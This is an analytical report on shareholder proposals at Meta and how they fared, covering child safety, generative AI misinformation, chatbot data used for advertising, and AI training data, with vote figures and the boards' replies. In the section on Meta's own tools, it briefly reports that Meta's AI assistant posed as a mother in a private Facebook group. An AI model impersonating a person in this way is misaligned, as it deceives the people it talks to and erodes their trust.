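| 2021 | Same | about 17% | 56% |
| 2022 | Same | about 17% | 57% |
| 2023 | Targets and figures on harm | 16.3% | 54% |
| 2024 | Same | 18.5% | 59% |
| 2025 | Report with targets and figures | 13.4% | about 43% |
| 2026 | Study of tying pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11% |

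Proxy Impact supplied the independent figures for 2020 to 2024. The 2025 figure comes from subtracting all Class B votes from the "against" total in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025), and the 2026 figure is from *Meta AGM Results*. The official results for 2021 and 2022 are estimates, calculated from the independent figures using the ratio between the two columns in other years.

The filers changed their request twice, each time after three votes on the previous one. After three votes, the resubmission threshold rises to 25%, which no child safety proposal has reached. The filers have not said that the threshold influenced them, but a new request at least let them argue that the subject was new.

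The 2026 result makes this harder, because 3.4% is below even the lowest threshold, 5%. Meta did not try to exclude any proposals in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). In 2027, it would have good grounds to exclude another proposal on pay and child safety, and could argue that a broader child safety proposal covers the same subject.

### Why support fell in 2026

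Support was already falling before the proposal turned to executive pay, so that change can't fully explain the decline. Support dropped from 59% of the independent vote in 2024 to about 43% in 2025, although the request had barely changed and Glass Lewis recommended voting for the proposal.

There is good evidence of a wider decline. Glass Lewis found that average support for AI-related proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The mix of proposals changed each year, so weaker proposals may explain some of the fall. A closer comparison is with the proposals on online hate on Meta's own ballot, where independent support fell from about 47% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. If support for child safety proposals had fallen at the same rate, it would have been around 20% rather than 11%.

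Support for some other proposals rose slightly, including one to end the dual-class structure and one on the data Meta uses to train AI, which won 9.9% of the official vote in 2025 and 10.2% in 2026.

The change of request may explain the rest of the fall, but the evidence is circumstantial. Independent holders were not content with how Meta handles pay, since 87% of them voted in 2026 for an annual vote on it. But wanting a vote on pay is different from wanting a particular measure in the bonus formula. Glass Lewis concluded from the low votes on AI governance that investors still let boards decide how to organise their oversight. The child safety proposal asked only for a feasibility study, but it pointed the board towards one specific remedy.

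The proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis may also have withdrawn their support. Both backed the proposals in 2020 and 2023, and the filers publicised it. The filers mentioned no endorsement in their 2026 press release (PR Newswire, 2026), but this is weak evidence, because they didn't mention Glass Lewis's support in their 2025 release either. An endorsement doesn't guarantee a good result anyway. In 2025 Glass Lewis also supported a separate proposal on deepfakes in child exploitation, which won only about 21% of the independent vote.

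The child safety proposal received 500 million fewer votes in 2026 than in 2025. A handful of fund managers could have caused most of that drop, without thousands of investors changing their minds. Vanguard, BlackRock and FMR, the parent of Fidelity, together owned about 19% of Meta in spring 2025, or some 486 million shares. The vote totals don't show how any of them voted.

### The board's case against the pay proposal

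The 2026 proposal asked the board's compensation committee to study whether senior executives' pay could depend partly on progress on child safety. The Intercommunity Peace and Justice Center (IPJC), a Catholic group, has the full text on its website. The board gave four reasons to vote against the proposal, and Proxy Impact answered each in its letter to shareholders.

The board said Meta already prioritizes helping to keep young people safe online. Proxy Impact replied that documents from the recent lawsuits showed Meta had known about harm and done little to stop it. The charge is serious, but it is more about Meta's record than about whether a pay formula would improve that record.

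Proxy Impact's argument is more convincing than the board's claim that the existing pay structure supports the company's priorities. Meta's 2025 bonus plan had four priorities, none with a fixed weight, and one was progress on "societal issues related to our business". When the company explained the bonuses it paid, it cited revenue, user growth, wearable devices and AI, but not societal issues. In March 2026, on the day of the Los Angeles verdict, Meta also filed a plan with stock awards of up to about $900 million for an executive. The awards pay out in full only if the company is worth $9 trillion by 2031.

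The board also argued that the compensation committee is best placed to design executive pay. Proxy Impact agreed, and pointed out that the proposal asked that committee to do the study. The board's last argument was that a report would bring shareholders no additional benefit. Proxy Impact replied that the board had offered no analysis to support this. That criticism is fair, but the board makes the same claim in nearly the same words against other proposals.

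A bigger weakness of the proposal is that it would hardly affect Zuckerberg. He takes a salary of $1, with no performance bonus and no stock awards tied to results. Yet by Proxy Impact's own account, he overruled staff on chatbots and rejected a ban on Instagram's beauty filters. A new bonus formula would change the incentives of the people who report to him, but he could still overrule them.

The choice of measure would matter even more once executive pay depended on it. Proxy Impact suggests using data that Meta already has, such as abuse reports, harassment reports and removals of underage accounts. An executive could improve some of these numbers by looking less hard for abuse or making it harder to report. Proxy Impact cites research that found such pay schemes fail when the targets are vague or carry little weight. Meta has still not published the child safety targets that the filers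 requested in 2023, so the committee would have had to start with those.

### The verdicts and the settlement

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms while sexual predators were targeting children there. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing products that harm young people, and awarded $6 million. The Los Angeles case was a test case for more than 2,400 others. A Delaware court ruled that month that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against such claims, because the claims arose from deliberate design choices.

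In April the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram were failing to keep out children under 13, who could enter a false date of birth. The maximum fine would be 6% of Meta's annual revenue, or about $12 billion.

In August a New Mexico judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance, ordered it to pay another $567 million and imposed safety requirements. Later that month Meta agreed to pay more than $17 billion to settle claims by families and 29 state attorneys general that it had designed its platforms to be addictive, according to As You Sow. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. For ten years it must also cap teenagers' daily use at two hours, silence their notifications while they are at school and lock them out overnight. Thousands of other lawsuits remained, with the next trials due in October.

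Some of these terms directly address the compulsive use that Proxy Impact had described in May. They are far more specific than anything the investors had requested in their proposals.

### Whether ignoring shareholders cost Meta $17 billion

As You Sow claims that investors warned Meta for seven years about the exact risks behind the settlement, and that Zuckerberg's votes let the company ignore them.

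The investors foresaw much of the New Mexico case. In 2020 Proxy Impact told shareholders that Meta could become liable for the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, and recommended checking users' ages and keeping minors off encrypted messaging. Six years later New Mexico's attorney general asked the court for mandatory age verification and limits on encrypted messaging for minors.

The settlement, by contrast, was about addictive design. Proxy Impact's proposals did not cover mental health until 2023, after the press had published Meta's internal research on teenage girls. The 2024 proposal mentioned addictive algorithms, but only by citing 42 states that had already sued. PRI's *Report on enforcement of community standards and user content at Meta* contains an earlier reference to harm to teenage girls, also based on the company's own research. On addiction, the investors were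 mostly repeating others' warnings.

Proxy Impact says that Meta identified its products as addictive to children as early as 2017, and that in 2019 it stopped a study after finding that people who gave up Facebook and Instagram for a week were less anxious, depressed and lonely. These claims rest largely on material from the lawsuits against Meta. If they are right, Meta's leaders already knew about the problem and chose not to act, and they would have learned little from a report written by their own company.

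A report could still have helped by making that knowledge public. The New Mexico jury punished Meta for misleading its users, and a company that publishes honest figures every year is harder to accuse of that. But the families suing Meta could have used the same figures as evidence, so its lawyers had a reason to resist. The proposals also let Meta leave out confidential information, so it could have met the request with a report that revealed very little.

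A report had the best chance of preventing harm in the area of encryption. The filers wanted the report by February 2021, almost three years before Meta began encrypting Messenger, so Meta would have had time to add safeguards first.

The $17 billion figure also excludes the cost of acting sooner. Proxy Impact itself warns that redesigning the platforms could reduce the time people spend on them and make advertising less effective. Meta kept that advertising revenue while it delayed, and the settlement equals only about a month of its total revenue. The investors' warnings were often good, particularly on sexual exploitation, but there is no sound way to calculate how much of the $17 billion Meta would have saved by acting on them.

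## Generative AI, misinformation and chatbot data

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech on request, became the subject of Proposal 6 at Meta's May 2024 meeting. Arjuna Capital led the filing for shareholder John B. Alexander, according to Meta (2024). Open MIC co-filed the proposal for two foundations, Marguerite Casey and Woodcock. Meta lists the other co-filer as Mary Hawkins, while Open MIC names the campaign group Ekō, which probably represented her. Arjuna and Open MIC are ICCR affiliates, and ICCR (2024) lists the proposal in its resolutions database.

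The filers asked the board to report every year on Meta's role in spreading misinformation (false content) and disinformation (false content meant to deceive) made with generative AI. Each report was to cover the risks to Meta and the public, Meta's plans to address them and how it would measure the results. Arjuna was most concerned with measurement. In ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go “Beyond Platitudes”*, its associate Julia Cedarholm complained that technology companies had offered only platitudes about ethical AI and said investors wanted figures.

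### Meta's own tools and content from elsewhere

The request covered both false content that Meta's AI tools generate and false content that people make with other tools and post on Meta's platforms. Meta has much more control over the first kind, because it can train its model differently, refuse a request or mark the output. When someone uploads an image made with another company's software, Meta has to work out whether it is AI-generated, whether it is misleading and how widely to show it.

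Arjuna's evidence about Meta's own tools was mostly about mistakes, and it showed little about whether anyone was using the tools to deceive voters. In one test, Llama 2, the model behind Meta's assistant, made things up, or "hallucinated", in 48% of its answers. Meta had already released Llama 3 when Arjuna cited the test. Arjuna also cited a case in which Meta's assistant posed as a mother in a private Facebook group.

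The evidence about content made with other companies' AI tools was stronger. Six days before the meeting, *A message to META investors* (2024) described a test by Ekō and India Civil Watch International during India's election. The researchers submitted 22 inflammatory political ads in five languages, with images made in Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E. Some ads called for violence against Muslims, and two claimed that voting machines were being destroyed. Meta approved 14 of the ads within 24 hours, and the researchers withdrew them before any user saw them.

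Those 14 ads broke Meta's rules on hate speech, incitement or misinformation, and many would have done so with ordinary photographs. The test therefore showed a failure to check ads more than a difficulty with AI images. AI did make the ads quicker and cheaper to produce, which matters if Meta's checks already miss most ads that break its rules.

### The risks Arjuna described to investors

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from being sued over what their users post. Arjuna's most distinctive argument was that this law probably would not protect Meta when Meta's own model writes a false statement, because the company's technology would have created the content. Meta could reply that a chatbot only responds to a user's prompt and draws on text that other people wrote. The outcome depends on whether a court considers Meta at least partly the author.

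Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, later sued Meta after its chatbot allegedly called him a white nationalist. Meta settled in August 2025 and agreed to take him on as a consultant to help reduce such errors, according to LegalReader's *Anti-DEI Conservative Settles Defamation Lawsuit with Meta* (2025). The case shows that a chatbot's false statements can lead to a claim that Meta chooses to settle, but the settlement set no precedent on Section 230.

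Arjuna also listed older lawsuits, including claims in which plaintiffs demanded more than $150 billion over violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. These lawsuits are weaker support for the argument because they concerned users' posts and the figure is not a court award.

Arjuna warned that false content could sway elections and weaken trust in institutions. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, had said it was striking how little anyone had used AI systematically to disrupt elections. Arjuna called this untrue and cited news reports from Taiwan, Indonesia, Argentina and India. But AI content can circulate widely in a campaign without changing the result. Arjuna also wrongly listed Turkey and Ukraine among the countries electing a president in 2024. Turkey had voted in 2023, and Ukraine held no election because it was at war.

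The regulatory risk came mainly from the EU's AI Act, which requires labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Arjuna cited fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but that maximum applies to banned uses of AI, so it overstates the fine Meta would risk by failing to label a deepfake.

Finally, Arjuna argued that false content can harm the whole economy. Large funds own shares in thousands of companies, so they can lose money elsewhere even if the content is good for Meta's business. That risk gives them a reason to want the report even if acting on it would cost Meta money. In 2023, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Facebook and other platforms, and the US stock market fell but soon recovered. Arjuna offered no estimate of lasting losses.

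### The board's objection

The board told shareholders that Meta was already working to identify AI-generated content. Meta added visible markers, invisible watermarks and metadata (information stored inside the file) to realistic images made with its own AI feature. It was also developing common standards with the industry so that its systems could detect markers in images from other companies' tools and label them. It planned to require users to disclose realistic AI video and audio. Since January 2024, it had required advertisers to disclose some uses of AI in political ads.

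These measures mostly show where content came from, not whether it is true. Meta's systems can also miss an image whose maker has removed the marker. The board acknowledged this and said Meta was working on software to detect unmarked AI content and on watermarks that are harder to remove. Meta relied on more than 90 fact-checking partners, working in over 60 languages, to assess whether posts were true.

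The board also argued that Meta should catch harmful content regardless of whether AI made it. This is a sensible rule for moderators, but it does not show how often Meta catches such content, which is what the filers asked. Under this rule, Meta should have caught the ads that Ekō submitted in India.

The weakest claim by Meta's board was that the company already published enough. The board pointed to quarterly reports on enforcing its content rules and to lists of the most-viewed posts. Arjuna replied that the enforcement reports did not assess how Meta handled misinformation. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its content decisions, had recommended publishing such figures every quarter, but Meta had not done so, saying the task was complex and would take substantial resources. That may be true, but it means the information the filers wanted was not already available.

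### The vote and similar proposals elsewhere

ISS recommended voting for the proposal, and two asset managers, Comgest and Rothschild & Co, announced their support before the vote. The proposal received 838,763,123 votes for and 4,175,425,461 against, an official result of 16.7% in favor, according to PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Excluding the Class B votes leaves about 726 million against and raises support to 53.6% among the remaining shareholders.

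Open MIC has published two figures for this independent vote. *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*, released a week after the meeting, gives 53.6%, as does Open MIC's campaign page, *AI Misinformation and Disinformation*. *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) gives 56.3%. According to this later release, the count also excludes a small group of other insiders. To reach 56.3% that way, Open MIC would have had to remove another 75 million votes against, which is a lot for a small group, so it is more likely that someone swapped two digits.

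Arjuna and its partners filed much the same request at Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent. Microsoft shareholders voted first, in December 2023, after former Nirvana bassist Krist Novoselic presented the proposal (Goldman, 2024, *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*).

| Proposal on AI misinformation | Support, excluding insiders' extra votes |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | 21.2% |
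| Meta, May 2024 | 53.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | 45.7% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | 28.9% |

Microsoft has only one class of voting shares, so its official result should be compared with Meta's 53.6% rather than Meta's 16.7%. Support may have been higher at Meta and Alphabet because both make AI models and also run large platforms, such as Facebook and YouTube, on which false content can spread. Microsoft's main business is software and cloud computing. Timing may also have mattered, since investors had six more months to learn about the subject before the Meta vote than before Microsoft's.

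A different filer, Vancity Investment Management, submitted the 2026 proposal at Alphabet with Open MIC's support. It focused on false answers from Google's own AI, including the summaries at the top of search results. Research cited in Open MIC's *Google's AI Misinformation Risk* found false claims in nearly 17% of these summaries. Shareholder support was still well below the 2024 level, in line with the wider fall in votes for AI proposals.

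### What happened after the 2024 vote

There is no sign that Meta wrote the report. The closest it came was a December 2024 post in which it said AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. This figure was relevant to the filers' subject and favoured Clegg's view over Arjuna's. But it covered only what fact-checkers had reviewed, so it did not measure how much false content Meta had missed.

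A month later Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users add notes to posts instead. Fact-checking was one of the main safeguards Meta's board had cited against the proposal, and a source of the data behind the 1% figure. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for making its wider changes to content rules "hastily", according to a passage by NorthStar in Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026).

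The filers did not get a second vote at Meta in 2025, and the reason is unclear. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary* lists proposals that year on deepfakes and AI data, but none on AI misinformation in general. The 16.7% support in the first vote was easily enough to allow a second under the resubmission rule. Open MIC says it refiled at Microsoft in July 2024 and mentions no second attempt at Meta.

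Microsoft's response suggests that a general report on AI would not have ended the campaign. The company released its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024, but Open MIC said the report did not meet key demands in the proposal. Shareholders rejected the refiled proposal that December, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI’s risks to its business*.

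### Chatbot conversations and advertising

In 2026 Mercy Investment Services, the ICCR member that had led the campaign for a human rights assessment of targeted advertising, filed a new proposal about AI. The Norwegian fund manager Storebrand and Dana Investment Advisors co-filed it. In October 2025 Meta had announced that from 16 December it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI to personalise the ads and other content they see.

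Mercy asked the board to oversee and publish a data protection impact assessment of this practice. Under EU law, a company carries out such an assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The company describes what it does with the data, assesses whether that is necessary, and sets out the risks and safeguards. Mercy specifically wanted Meta to explain how it ensures appropriate use of the conversations and how people can opt out.

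The concern is that people tell a chatbot things they would not post. A "like" on a running page suggests an interest in sport, but a conversation may reveal that someone took up running after a heart attack or a divorce. Mercy said users could not fully opt out, because Meta would still collect their conversations even if they changed their ad preferences.

The board replied that Meta had notified users and given them controls over ads and feeds. It also said Meta does not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. This substantial safeguard covers some of the most intimate subjects in Mercy's proposal.

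The board's promise covers ads but not the personalised content Mercy had also asked about, such as the posts and videos Meta recommends. The safeguard also depends on software recognising a sensitive subject. Someone with diabetes might ask for low-sugar recipes without mentioning the condition, and the board did not say how Meta treats such a conversation or how often its systems make mistakes. The board also did not dispute that users could not fully opt out.

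Mercy's proposal won 6.6% of the official vote and 21.3% of the independent vote, according to Minette's *Insider Shares at Tech Companies Present Governance Risk to Investors* (2026). Minette runs shareholder advocacy at Mercy, but Meta's published totals give the same percentages. The proposal's independent support was less than half that of Mercy's 2024 proposal on targeted ads.

### The National Legal and Policy Center's proposals

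A different AI proposal did better at the same meeting. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group outside the ICCR campaign, asked Meta to report on the risks of using data unethically or illegally to develop and run its AI. NLPC was concerned about personal information, copyrighted works and companies' confidential data. Its request closely followed Arjuna's wording from 2024, including the annual report, the risks to "public welfare" and the measurement of results.

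NLPC also put the request to shareholders in 2025, arguing that Meta's record on data could damage its AI business and that better privacy would set the company apart from Microsoft and Alphabet (NLPC 2025). The proposal officially won 9.9% of the vote that year, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. In 2026 it won 10.2%, or 32.9% of the independent vote.

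In its 2026 reply, the board said that Meta trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's chats with its AI. It does not train them on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the conversation shares them with the AI. Meta therefore uses the chats that worried Mercy both to personalise ads and to build new models.

NLPC's proposal received about 176 million more votes than Mercy's. Its conservative origin may have helped with some investors, although another conservative group's proposal, on visas for foreign workers, won only 0.2%. NLPC's subject was also broader, and copyright claims are an easily understood financial risk. At Microsoft, a nearly identical request won 36.2% in 2024, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, but a similar one won only 13.4% in 2025, according to Microsoft.

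### AI proposals for the 2027 meeting

Investors have until 17 December 2026 to submit proposals for Meta's 2027 proxy statement. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, has already filed one asking Meta to disclose how much its AI investments earn. It has filed similar proposals at Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle. The group's *Artificial Intelligence* says none of these companies has disclosed its revenue from AI products or the revenue it would need for a competitive return.

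This proposal concerns AI's financial returns rather than its harms, so it may appeal to funds that have stopped supporting proposals on social issues. Those funds have reason to be interested, since alarm over AI spending cut Meta's market value by $214 billion in October 2025, according to NorthStar's text in the 2026 proxy statement. As You Sow and its allies plan more proposals on child safety and content governance, but have not said whether these will cover generative AI.

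If NLPC filed its AI proposal a third time, Meta could exclude it, because its 10.2% support is below the 15% needed after two votes. Mercy's chatbot proposal won enough votes to be resubmitted, but Meta could argue that it covers substantially the same subject as the earlier proposals on targeted advertising. If that argument succeeded, the threshold would rise to 25%, and Mercy might have to go to court to get the proposal back on the ballot.
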